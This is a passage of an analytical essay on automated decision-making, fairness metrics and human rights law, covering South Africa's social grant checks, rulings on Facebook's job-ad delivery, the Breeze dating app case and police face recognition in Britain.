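It is hard to say how many people the automated checks wrongly excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the new rules took effect in April 2022, but those rules also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350. The government later raised it to R624 to settle a court case. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and SASSA approved 8.3 million of them.

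The applicants cited a 2021 report by a National Treasury team and SALDRU, a South African research unit. The report suggested that the system wrongly rejected 35% of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. The researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data, which were more than a year old, and from how often people moved in and out of work. They did not count actual mistakes, and their estimate predates the 2022 rules. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the appeal hearing the applicants put the database error rate at 33%.

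### What the High Court held

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign organisation, brought the case with affidavits from 79 grant applicants. They relied mainly on section 27 of the South African constitution, which gives everyone a right of access to social security, including social assistance for people who cannot support themselves. The state must take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to realise this right progressively.

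In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour. He agreed that the state needed safeguards against fraud, but held that these had to be reasonable and fair. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and he called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's own records up to date. He found the bank check unreasonable because it took no account of why someone had received money. He also concluded that the government was using both checks to keep the number of recipients down and save money.

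Twala did make one comparison relevant to equality. People could apply for other social grants in person, and he found no good reason to treat applicants for this grant differently. He compared the rules of different grants, but not the error rates for groups such as women and men.

| Rule or practice | What the court ordered |
|---|---|
| Online applications only | Invalid; people may also apply at SASSA's offices |
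| Counting any deposit as income | Income means regular money from work, business or investments |
| Counting gifts as financial support | Support must be regular, and the person must have a legal right to it |
| Database and bank checks | Invalid |
| No new evidence on appeal | Invalid; applicants may submit it |
| Paying only while the budget lasts | Invalid |
| Leaving approved applicants unpaid | Unlawful; SASSA must produce a plan within four months |
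| A grant of R370 and a threshold of R624 | Invalid; the minister must produce a plan within four months to raise both over time |

The applicants did not win everything. The judge let SASSA keep asking people how they supported themselves and how much money they had received, as long as it applied the narrower definition of income to their answers. He also declined to set a new grant amount, leaving that to the government.

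The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026 and had not given judgment by November 25, so the order is not final. Meanwhile, the government has extended the grant to March 2028.

### The government's arguments about fraud and cost

The National Treasury argued that any programme spending public money needs checks to ensure that only eligible people benefit. It considered the bank check the most reliable evidence of a person's means, and warned that without it the state would pay people who did not need the grant. At the appeal hearing, counsel for SASSA said that the system held about 15 million people and that requiring human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis", as Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports. He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected.

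The programme's scale is a good reason to automate some of the work. But the High Court judgment contains no estimate of how many ineligible people the bank check stops. Without one, nobody can say how many improper payments the state avoids for each eligible person it refuses.

The Treasury told the appeal judges that the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income threshold rose. It had told the High Court that ignoring loans and gifts when calculating income could add as much as R60 billion a year. South Africa spent about R250 billion a year on all social grants, and the government was already running a large deficit. The applicants' lawyers replied that the Treasury had presented the maximum costs, and that the R20 increase in 2024 had cost about R2 billion.

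Correcting mistakes would cost less than raising the grant. Paying R370 a month to each of the 4.5 million people in the 2021 estimate would cost about R20 billion a year. That is still roughly 60% of the grant's 2024/25 budget, so the Treasury's concern is serious.

The constitution limits the state's duty to its available resources, and judges are badly placed to choose between grants, schools and hospitals. Twala answered that the government could not call its obligations unaffordable without explaining its choices. Whether or not the appeal court agrees, a shortage of money is a better argument for a lower threshold than for inaccurate checks. A lower threshold at least directs the money to the poorest people, while checks against an outdated database exclude people because of jobs they no longer have.

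### Equal error rates can still be too high

Applying a fairness metric here means treating each refusal as a flag, so the false positive rate is the share of eligible applicants whom the system refuses. Suppose two systems each assess 1,000 eligible people from group A and 1,000 from group B.

| | Careless system | Careful system |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused in group A | 350 (35%) | 20 (2%) |
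| Eligible people refused in group B | 350 (35%) | 60 (6%) |
| Difference between the groups | 0 points | 4 points |
| Total eligible people refused | 700 | 80 |

The careless system has equal false positive rates, while the careful one is three times as likely to refuse an eligible person from group B as one from group A. Yet people in both groups are much more likely to receive their money from the careful system.

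Let a and b be the false positive rates of two equally large groups. The overall level of error is m = (a + b)/2, and the difference between the groups is d = b − a. The difference can be zero at any level of error, even if the system refuses everybody. An agency that cares only about the difference could remove it by refusing 40 more eligible people in group A. Lowering the overall level of error, however, limits the difference, which can never exceed 2m because neither rate can be negative. Reducing m to 1% would limit the difference to two percentage points.

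This criticism applies to relying on the difference alone. A fairness researcher has to calculate both rates to compare them, and would almost certainly notice that both were 35%. But an equal-error test gives her no reason to call the careless system unacceptable. The right to social assistance does, because each eligible person has a claim to the grant regardless of how the agency treats everyone else.

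However, human rights law sets no maximum error rate. Twala quoted an earlier ruling that the constitution does not hold the government to "an impossible standard of perfection". Whether 2% is acceptable would depend on what people lose and how quickly they can get a mistake corrected. The careful system might also discriminate unlawfully against group B, and its low overall error rate would not excuse that.

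Comparing groups could have strengthened the South African case. For instance, women who collect money for relatives might fail the bank check more often than men, and rural people might struggle more with the online form. The applicants argued that the barriers affected poor and rural people most, but the judge did not need error rates to rule for them.

Data on decisions, and any confusion matrix built from them, would also have missed the people who never applied. The government estimated that 18.3 million people of eligible age had incomes below the threshold. In March 2023, 14 million people applied, so if the estimate was right, at least 4.3 million people in that group did not. Some may have had good reason not to, such as already receiving another grant, but others may have been unable to use the online form.

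### Would an accuracy test have exposed the errors?

An ordinary accuracy test would probably have been enough for the database checks. SASSA could have selected a few hundred refused applicants at random and checked whether they had a job or a student grant. The 2021 report suggested that false rejections might account for almost all rejections at the time, in which case even a small sample would have revealed the problem.

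The bank check is different because its result depends on the definition of income. Suppose a woman with no income of her own receives R700 to pass on to her sister. SASSA's definition puts her over the threshold, so a test using that definition would record a correct refusal. Under the High Court's definition she is eligible, and the refusal is a mistake. The court had to interpret the law before anyone could measure the error rate properly. A careful auditor might have questioned SASSA's definition, much as Obermeyer and colleagues questioned the use of cost as a measure of illness, but could not have made the agency change it.

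The failure rate of appeals could also have misled officials into thinking the original decisions were right. According to Roberts, the applicants told the appeal court that 99% of appeals failed. But the rules did not allow applicants to submit new evidence, so someone with an outdated database entry had little chance of proving it wrong. The government conceded in the High Court that the appeals process was too narrow.

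The government accepted that its databases were unreliable, and SASSA's own reports had described the bank check as a blunt instrument. Another accuracy test would have given officials a more precise figure for a problem they already knew about. The court case required officials to justify the checks, and if the order survives the appeal, they will have to stop using them.

### Neither system is known to have used machine learning

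The South African checks were fixed rules that matched names against databases and compared deposits with a threshold. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, connects the case to AI because many AI systems also make automated decisions. He adds that such decisions are not inherently unlawful. The connection is reasonable, but the case is not evidence about how a trained model performs. It is less certain what kind of system SyRI was, because the court could only assume that the state's description of it was accurate.

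Most of the reasoning does not depend on the technology. A machine learning model can also refuse too many eligible people in every group, and an accuracy test is only as good as the definition of eligibility used to label the data. The objection to secrecy might apply even more strongly to such a model. If the state described SyRI truthfully, it could have explained the system's points and cut-off to a judge in an afternoon, but disclosing a large neural network would not by itself explain why it flagged someone.

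The remedy may be harder to apply to a machine learning model. Twala could correct the meaning of "income" in a sentence, and SASSA could rewrite its rule to match. If a model had learned from years of decisions based on the old definition, the agency would have to relabel those cases and retrain it, then test its accuracy to see whether the correction had worked.

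## Facebook job advertisements and a dating app: who must prove what

The South African government admitted that its databases were unreliable, so the grant applicants hardly had to prove that part of their case. People who suspect a private company of discrimination seldom get such an admission. The company holds the data, and the people affected may not know they have grounds to complain. For example, a woman would not notice that Facebook had not shown her a job advertisement.

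The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent, state-funded body, assesses complaints of discrimination and advises companies that ask about their own practices. It has faced this problem in both roles. In 2025 it gave its opinion on a complaint about how Facebook distributes job advertisements. In 2023 the company behind the dating app Breeze asked the Institute what to do about a bias that the company only suspected.

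### What Global Witness tested

The campaign organisation Global Witness bought job advertisements on Facebook and looked at who saw them. It used real vacancies from the job site Indeed, with gender-neutral pictures and wording, according to an interview with one of the complainants' lawyers in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026). Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that the researchers asked only that the advertisements be shown to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. Facebook makes advertisers choose an objective, so the researchers chose to reach the users most likely to click on the link, and Facebook's algorithm selected who in that audience saw the advertisements.

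Global Witness did its first test in the United Kingdom in 2021. It then ran tests in six countries, which Ekklesia lists as France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK. The last column below assumes that equal numbers of women and men could have seen each advertisement.

| Job | Where | Who saw it | How much likelier that group was to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | Six countries | 90.9% men | 10 times |
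| Preschool teacher | Six countries | 78.6% women | 3.7 times |
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% women | 32 times |
| Chef | Netherlands | 79% men | 3.8 times |
| Mechanic | UK, 2021 | 96% men | 24 times |
| Nursery nurse | UK, 2021 | 95% women | 19 times |
| Pilot | UK, 2021 | 75% men | 3 times |
| Psychologist | UK, 2021 | 77% women | 3.3 times |

This is a test of statistical parity. False positive rates are of little use here because there is no record of who ought to have seen an advertisement for a mechanic's job. If Meta treated clicks as the right answer, its system might look very accurate. But if women have rarely clicked on such advertisements, perhaps because they have rarely seen them, an algorithm that learns from clicks will keep showing the advertisements to men.

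Global Witness could not see how many of the men and women on Facebook were qualified for each job. A 2021 study by Basileal Imana and two colleagues at the University of Southern California avoided this problem by comparing advertisements for pairs of jobs with the same requirements. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where most are women. Facebook showed the two advertisements to audiences with different proportions of women, and LinkedIn did not. Differences in qualifications are therefore unlikely to explain all of what Global Witness found, though they might explain some of it.

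### How the burden of proof moved to Meta

In 2023 Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took their findings to the Institute. They alleged discrimination by sex and age but could not inspect the algorithm. European equality law addresses this problem by shifting the burden of proof, as the Strasbourg court did in Hoogendijk. Once the complainant presents facts that create a presumption of discrimination, the company must show that the disparity has a non-discriminatory cause or an objective justification.

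The Institute followed these steps in its opinion 2025-17 of February 18, 2025. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, summarises the opinion in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*.

1. Showing job advertisements on Facebook is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook in Europe, must not discriminate by sex when it provides that service.
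2. Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination.
3. Meta had to rebut the presumption and failed.
4. Meta had therefore discriminated unlawfully. It had a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm reinforced stereotypes and to counteract them, and it had not shown that it did either.

Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. But Bureau Clara Wichmann's lawyer, Berty Bannor, told Anadolu Ajansı that Meta accepted at the hearing that the algorithm used data such as age, interests, location and gender. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* adds that Meta did not refute the claim that using gender in this way could promote stereotypes.

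Meta has mostly responded in public by pointing to its restrictions on advertisers. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that Meta bars advertisers from targeting job advertisements by gender in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories. This guards against sexist employers, but Global Witness had not targeted its advertisements by gender.

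Relevance would have been a more promising defence. Advertisers pay to reach people who may respond, and users presumably prefer advertisements that interest them. The Institute might well have accepted this as a legitimate aim, but Meta would still have had to show that it could not achieve the aim with less discrimination. That would have been difficult, because Meta had already built a system in the United States to reduce such gaps.

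A respondent can rebut the presumption. In October 2023 the Institute considered a complaint by a dark-skinned student who said that exam-monitoring software had not recognised her face properly. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes how her university proved that the software had not disadvantaged her compared with light-skinned students. A measured difference is also not always enough to establish discrimination. Global Witness had also found that Facebook showed its advertisements to some age groups more than others, but the Institute found no age discrimination.

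It is less obvious why the sex discrimination counted as indirect, since an algorithm that uses gender to choose an audience doesn't look very neutral. If the Institute had treated it as direct, Meta would have had far less room to justify it. But nobody outside the company knows how much gender itself affects the result, and Facebook can infer a good deal about people's gender from what they click on.

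The statistical evidence came from an inexpensive bias audit. A better audit might have separated the effect of gender from the effect of qualifications, but it could not have required Meta to explain itself at a hearing or to keep measuring.

### Neither European decision binds Meta

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the Institute's decisions resemble court judgments but are only advisory. Some news reports wrongly said that the Institute had ordered Meta to change its algorithm. The Institute cannot fine Meta for ignoring its opinion, but a court could take the opinion into account if the complainants sued. Bannor called the Meta decision a precedent because an equality body had confirmed for the first time that a large technology company has such a duty of care.

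France's rights defender, the Défenseur des droits, examined the same system after a parallel complaint. On October 10, 2025, it also found indirect discrimination based on sex, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France ensure their job advertisements do not discriminate, and set a three-month deadline. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports that Meta disagreed and said it was "assessing our options".

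The French decision is not binding either, but the rights defender can put more pressure on a company that refuses to comply. If a recommendation is ignored, the defender can issue a formal demand with a new deadline, and then publish a special report that names the offender (Défenseur des droits, *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025*, 2026). Bad publicity may not be much of a penalty for a company of Meta's size.

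### What the American settlement required

In the United States, by contrast, the Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. The two sides settled at once, so no court decided whether Meta had broken the law. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and agreed to build a system that would reduce the disparities.

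Under a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook had already stopped its algorithm from considering gender and age when finding audiences for job, housing and credit advertisements, but this evidently did not prevent gender imbalances in who saw them. ProPublica's *Facebook ads can still discriminate against women and older workers* reports that a company called Dolese used the new portal to advertise for drivers, with no preference for men or women. More than 20,000 people saw the advertisement in ten days, and 87% of them were men.

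The system that followed the 2022 settlement, called the Variance Reduction System, measures the outcome instead.

1. It takes the eligible audience, meaning all the users who match the advertiser's choices, and calculates each group's share.
2. Once enough people have seen the advertisement, it calculates each group's share of the actual audience. Meta does not record race, so it estimates it from surnames and census data about neighbourhoods. It also adds random noise to protect individuals' privacy.
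3. It adjusts how strongly the advertisement competes for the next available slots, to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one.

The gap between the two audiences is

variance = ½ × Σ |share of actual audience − share of eligible audience|,

added up over all the groups. With only two groups, this is simply the difference in percentage points. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 42% of the actual one, the variance is 8%.

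The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. An outside reviewer would check the results, and a federal court would oversee the agreement until June 27, 2026.

If half the eligible users were women, every job advertisement in the table above would have had a variance above 10%, and the receptionist advertisement's would have been 47%. But the settlement did not apply to these advertisements because, as Global Witness complained, it covered only housing advertisements and only users in the United States. Meta said it would also use the system for job and credit advertisements there.

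In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system with real advertisements and found that it reduced variance. However, advertisers paid more for each person they reached, so a given budget reached fewer people.

They also found weaknesses in the settlement. It counts impressions, so one woman who sees an advertisement ten times counts as much as ten women who see it once. It also allows Meta to meet the target by levelling down. Suppose the eligible audience is half women, and an advertisement gets 80 impressions from men and 20 from women, a variance of 30%. If Meta cuts the men's impressions to 25 and leaves the women's at 20, women receive 44% of the impressions and the variance falls to under 6%, which meets the target.

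| | Dutch opinion, 2025 | US settlement, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements covered | Jobs | Housing |
| Was there a finding of discrimination? | Yes, after Meta failed to rebut a presumption | No |
| What Meta had to do | Monitor stereotyping and counteract it | Bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one |
| Measure and target | No numerical target | Variance of 10% or less for most advertisements |
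| Who checks | Nobody in particular | An outside reviewer and a federal court |
| If Meta does not comply | Complainants may go to court | The court can enforce the agreement |

The Dutch opinion explains what was wrong better than the American settlement does, but the settlement led Meta to change its product. A duty to monitor stereotyping has little effect until someone chooses a measure and decides how large a gap is acceptable. The settlement did both, but Meta could then meet its target without checking whether more people were learning about homes they might want. A regulator could combine the two approaches by also setting a target for the number of people reached in each group. This would rule out levelling down, where the gap closes because fewer people in the better-served group see the ad.

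### How European courts read a disparity

European judges are unlikely to adopt a figure like 10% for every case. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell examined the case law and found that judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what counts as a disadvantage and how large it must be, and that they sometimes rely on common sense without statistics.

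One of the best-known cases is Seymour-Smith (1999), about a British rule that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. When the rule took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The EU's Court of Justice thought that this gap did not appear, on its face, large enough to show sex discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. The gap looks worse when we compare the people who did not qualify. The rule excluded 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to be excluded.

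Wachter and her colleagues concluded that developers cannot turn this body of law into a threshold in software without losing the judgment it depends on. Dutch officials ran into a related problem with student grants when they relied on statistics to decide whether a disparity was justified. Wachter's team still wanted companies, claimants and judges to start from the same figures, so they proposed a measure called conditional demographic disparity.

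Demographic disparity compares a group's share of the people who got the bad outcome with its share of those who got the good one. For women and a job advertisement, this is

DD = P(woman | not shown) − P(woman | shown).

A positive number means women are overrepresented among the people who missed the advertisement. The conditional version makes the same comparison within subgroups of people who are alike in some relevant way. Amazon, which added the measure to its bias-testing software, averages the subgroup results, weighted by subgroup size.

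Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men could see a job advertisement for a mechanic, and the algorithm is more likely to show it to people who often click on posts about cars.

| | Women shown | Men shown | Women not shown | Men not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often click on posts about cars | 50 | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Rarely do | 90 | 60 | 810 | 540 |
| Total | 140 | 260 | 860 | 740 |

Overall, women are 54% of those who did not see the advertisement and 35% of those who saw it, a disparity of 19 percentage points. The conditional disparity is zero, because women are 20% of both groups among people who often click on posts about cars and 60% of both groups among everyone else.

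Whether that clears the algorithm depends on the condition. If the two rows separated people who had trained as mechanics from people who had not, a judge might accept that training explained the gap. Clicks on posts about cars are a much weaker explanation, because many good mechanics never click on them and past clicks may reflect the stereotype that the complaint is about. The measure is useful because the parties must name the factor they think explains the disparity in order to apply it. Whether that factor is fair is a question of objective justification, which the measure can't resolve.

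It also requires data on the people who did not see the advertisement. Meta had this data and Global Witness did not, which is a good practical reason to place the burden of proof on the company.

### A dating app that reported itself

Breeze is a Dutch dating app with roughly 30,000 active users a month. It shows each user only a handful of profiles a day. When two people like each other, the app skips the chat and prompts them to arrange a date at a partner bar or restaurant. The matching model largely determines whom users can meet, because they can't keep scrolling past suggestions they dislike as they could on an app with endless profiles.

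The model learned from the text of people's profiles and from whom earlier users had liked. It had no access to photographs, and Breeze did not ask about ethnicity. But some users complained in a survey that their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity. Breeze investigated and concluded that the app probably showed dark-skinned people less often. The model favoured profiles with a high chance of a match. Most users were light-skinned, and Breeze believed that many people preferred to date within their own ethnic group.

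Ranking can turn a modest difference in popularity into a large difference in exposure. In a hypothetical dating app, 80 light-skinned users have chances of a like spread evenly between 7% and 17%, and 20 dark-skinned users have chances spread evenly between 5% and 15%. The averages are 12% and 10%. If the app shows only profiles with a chance above 13%, it shows 32 of the light-skinned users and 4 of the dark-skinned ones. Dark-skinned users' average chance of a like is a sixth lower, but they are half as likely to be shown.

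Breeze asked the Institute whether it could lawfully adjust the model, and how far it could go in improving dark-skinned users' chances. The Institute answered in September 2023 that users are free to prefer people of a certain ethnicity, but that a company providing a service may not discriminate. If the app worked considerably worse for dark-skinned users, they had less access to the service. The model did not use ethnicity, so any discrimination was indirect. Because Breeze had offered no justification, it was required to prevent the effect.

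The Institute also held that a correction would not count as positive discrimination, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged one. The law restricts positive discrimination quite tightly. For example, the Institute rejected a plan by Eindhoven University of Technology to reserve all its academic vacancies for women for a time, but accepted a later version limited to fields where women held fewer than 35% of posts. European courts might be stricter about algorithms. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite research by Hilde Weerts and colleagues, who agree with the Institute but think that courts following current EU case law would probably treat such corrections as quotas.

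Nobody proved that the bias existed. The Institute accepted Breeze's own assumptions, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that establishing a disadvantage would require statistical analysis. They also think Breeze could perhaps have justified its model. Finding people suitable dates is a plausible legitimate aim, and the company could probably show that the model produces more matches than random suggestions. The hard question would have been whether another workable method would have harmed dark-skinned users less. The Institute did not examine any of this, so its decision does not establish that Breeze broke the law.

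The burden of proof hardly mattered here, because Breeze had itself raised the suspicion of bias. This could discourage other companies from asking, since a company that never looks for bias is less likely to acquire a duty to correct it. But Breeze also gained some assurance that it could fix its model without facing a claim from light-skinned users, which a cautious company might value.

### Correcting a bias without data on ethnicity

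A company can reduce some biases without knowing who belongs to which group. Breeze could, for instance, guarantee every profile a minimum number of views or stop popular profiles from crowding out the rest. In the example above, either change would help the 16 dark-skinned and 48 light-skinned users whom the app never shows, without basing any decision on skin colour.

But Breeze could not tell whether the change had worked without knowing the ethnicity of at least a sample of its users. Guessing ethnicity from names or photographs would misclassify people and create records that data protection law is meant to restrict. More user surveys could reveal whether people still noticed a lack of diversity, but not how often the app showed each group.

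Meta had an easier task. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not to sex or age. Meta already knew the gender of most Facebook users, so it could have compared audiences by gender at any time.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data on ethnicity unless an exception applies. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Co-designing for Compliance* that explicit consent is the only exception likely to be relevant when a company monitors a system already in use. Consent must be freely given, but a job applicant may fear that refusing will count against her. A dating app user has less to lose by refusing, so consent might be more realistic for Breeze. The users who agree may still differ from those who refuse.

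Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act contains a further exception. It allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must limit access to the sensitive data, not pass it on to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

This exception has two gaps. He and colleagues read it as covering only the data used to train, validate and test a system before it goes on the market, even though the Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems afterwards. The exception also applies only to uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include placing targeted job advertisements but not arranging dates. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them,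 which would give a company like Breeze a clearer legal basis for testing its model.

He and colleagues developed a way to monitor hiring systems under the existing rules. Applicants give their data to an independent third party only after they know the outcome of their application, so they have less reason to fear refusing. The hiring company and the third party then calculate the fairness metrics together using multi-party computation, which keeps each person's answer secret from both.

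A simple version splits every answer into two numbers that look random. Suppose three people apply, and an answer of 1 means the applicant belongs to a minority.

| | Answer | Number sent to the company | Number sent to the third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 1 | 7 | −6 |
| Second applicant | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Third applicant | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 9 | −7 |

Neither side can work out an individual's answer from its own column, but when they add their totals, 9 and −7, they learn that two of the three applicants belong to a minority. They can do the same for the applicants who got an interview and then compare selection rates.

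The researchers tried their method with InfoJobs, a European recruitment platform with more than 10 million candidates. Getting enough applicants to trust the process and answer may be harder than the cryptography. If few do, the sample will be small and possibly unrepresentative, and InfoJobs's team wanted guidance on how many candidates a vacancy needs before a metric is meaningful. A small dating app would have the same difficulty, with fewer people to ask.

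## Police face recognition: equal error rates and the right to privacy

Police in England and Wales use cameras to scan faces in the street and compare them with photographs of people they want to find. ARTICLE 19 used face recognition as its example of a technology that could be equally accurate for every group and still threaten privacy. British scientists have since measured how accurate the technology is, and judges have ruled on whether its use violates the right to privacy.

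### How the cameras pick someone out

The English High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026) describes how London's Metropolitan Police uses the technology.

1. Officers draw up a watchlist of photographs, and the software turns each face into a set of numbers called a biometric template.
2. A camera films passers-by, and the software makes a template of each face.
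3. The software compares that template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. If a score exceeds a set threshold, officers receive an alert. They compare the two images and decide whether to approach the person.
5. If there is no alert, the software deletes the passer-by's template immediately.

The threshold was 0.6 until the summer of 2024, when the force raised it to 0.62 and then to 0.64. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the list.

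The length of the watchlist matters as well. If q is the chance of a false match in a single comparison and W is the number of people on the list, the false positive rate is

FPR = 1 − (1 − q)^W ≈ qW.

In tests at a threshold of 0.6, the false positive rate was 0.002% with 1,000 people on the watchlist and 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000, with 10,000. The force's watchlists in 2023 and 2024 had about 10,000 to 17,000 names. By the formula, the false positive rate for the longest would be about 1 in 3,500.

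Even such low rates can mean that many alerts are wrong, because few of the people who pass a camera are wanted. Suppose 100,000 people pass, 20 of them are on a list of 10,000, and the system recognises 18. It would also raise about 17 false alerts, so nearly half the alerts would be wrong. London's actual results from January to early September 2024 were much better, with one false alert for every 33,435 faces and 2.1% of alerts false.

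One of those alerts concerned Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who tries to keep young people in London out of gangs. In February 2024 the system matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He showed them a photograph of his passport on his phone. The force later paid him a settlement.

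### What the tests found for different groups

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. About 400 volunteers of different ages, sexes and ethnic origins walked past police cameras in 2022, and the laboratory later ran the footage through the software. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results.

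At a threshold of 0.6, neither false positives nor correct matches differed significantly by ethnicity or sex. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly flagged Black people more often. The police and the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) both described these results accurately. The police emphasised that they could choose a setting with no significant difference, while Big Brother Watch emphasised that the setting only mitigated the software's race and sex biases.

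Finding no significant difference does not prove that the rates are equal, particularly when errors are so rare. Suppose the cameras scanned 30,000 faces from each of two groups, and the actual false positive rates were 1 in 6,000 for one group and 1 in 3,000 for the other. The system would produce about 5 false alerts in the first group and 10 in the second, and a standard significance test would usually miss the difference.

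The laboratory found a much larger disparity in a different system, which police use for retrospective searches. They submit a picture of an unknown suspect to the Police National Database, and software looks for similar faces. The National Physical Laboratory's *Cognitec NPL Equitability Report* (2025) gives these false positive rates at one of the lower settings it tested.

| Group | False positive rate |
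|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Comparing only Black and white people would have hidden that most of these errors fell on Black women. The Home Office accepted the findings and, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only a week before publication. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

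In November 2026 the government said that forces could start using the replacement in 2027. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has also tested Corsight's Apollo 4, another program for live use, on the images it collected in 2022. Reusing these images makes the programs easier to compare, but any group that had too few volunteers in 2022 is still too small in the later tests.

### Bridges v South Wales Police, ground by ground

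Police cameras in Cardiff probably scanned Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and nobody stopped him. He challenged the force on five grounds, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted three of them in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

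| Ground | Result |
|---|---|
| The interference with private life had no adequate legal basis | Bridges won |
| It was disproportionate | Bridges lost |
| The data protection impact assessment was deficient | Bridges won |
| The force lacked a proper policy document on sensitive data | Bridges lost |
| The force had breached its equality duty | Bridges won |

On legality, the judges asked whom the force could look for and where it could put the cameras. The force's documents allowed a watchlist to include anyone "where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anybody, and gave no criteria for choosing locations. Individual officers therefore had too much discretion over both.

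More accurate software would not have solved this problem. Bridges was a true negative, so the system had classified him correctly. The courts still held that it had interfered with his private life, because it had taken biometric data from his face and compared it with the watchlist, even though it deleted the data almost at once. The same applies to everyone the cameras scan, whatever their ethnic group. Even with a false positive rate of zero for every group, the force would still have needed rules on whom to seek and where.

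The data protection assessment was inadequate largely because of this first mistake. The force had assumed that its use of the cameras complied with Article 8, so it had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or how to reduce them. The ground about the policy document failed because both scans took place before the law requiring the document came into force.

The equality ground is the closest to fairness research. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The court found that the force had never tried to establish, either itself or through an independent body, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. It did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the judges understood, but they held that this did not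 release the force from its duty. They also rejected the argument that a human check of every alert was enough.

Of the force's 290 alerts, 82% of those for women were false, compared with 66% of those for men. The force attributed the gap to women on the watchlist whose features were unusually generic. These percentages are false discovery rates. Calculating false positive rates would have required knowing how many women and men had walked past, but nobody could know this because the software had deleted their data to protect their privacy.

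The National Physical Laboratory avoided that conflict two years later by testing with volunteers who agreed to give their details. The judges had said they hoped every force would do all it reasonably could to make sure its software was not biased. Human rights and equality law thus gave the police a reason to commission an ordinary bias audit, but the court left others to decide how to run one and how large a difference would be unacceptable.

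But data from volunteers cannot fully replace data from the street. The Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts from its live cameras in the year to September 2025, eight of them for Black people. If 30% of the people scanned were Black and the false positive rates were equal, at least eight of ten false alerts would be for Black people about one time in 600. If half of the people scanned were Black, this would happen about one time in 18. Without knowing who walked past the cameras, or how closely they resembled people on the watchlist, an auditor cannot tell how much of the imbalance comes from the software.

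### Glukhin v Russia: finding a peaceful protester

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist holding a banner. Police found pictures of this on Telegram, identified him and arrested him there a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of his solo demonstration.

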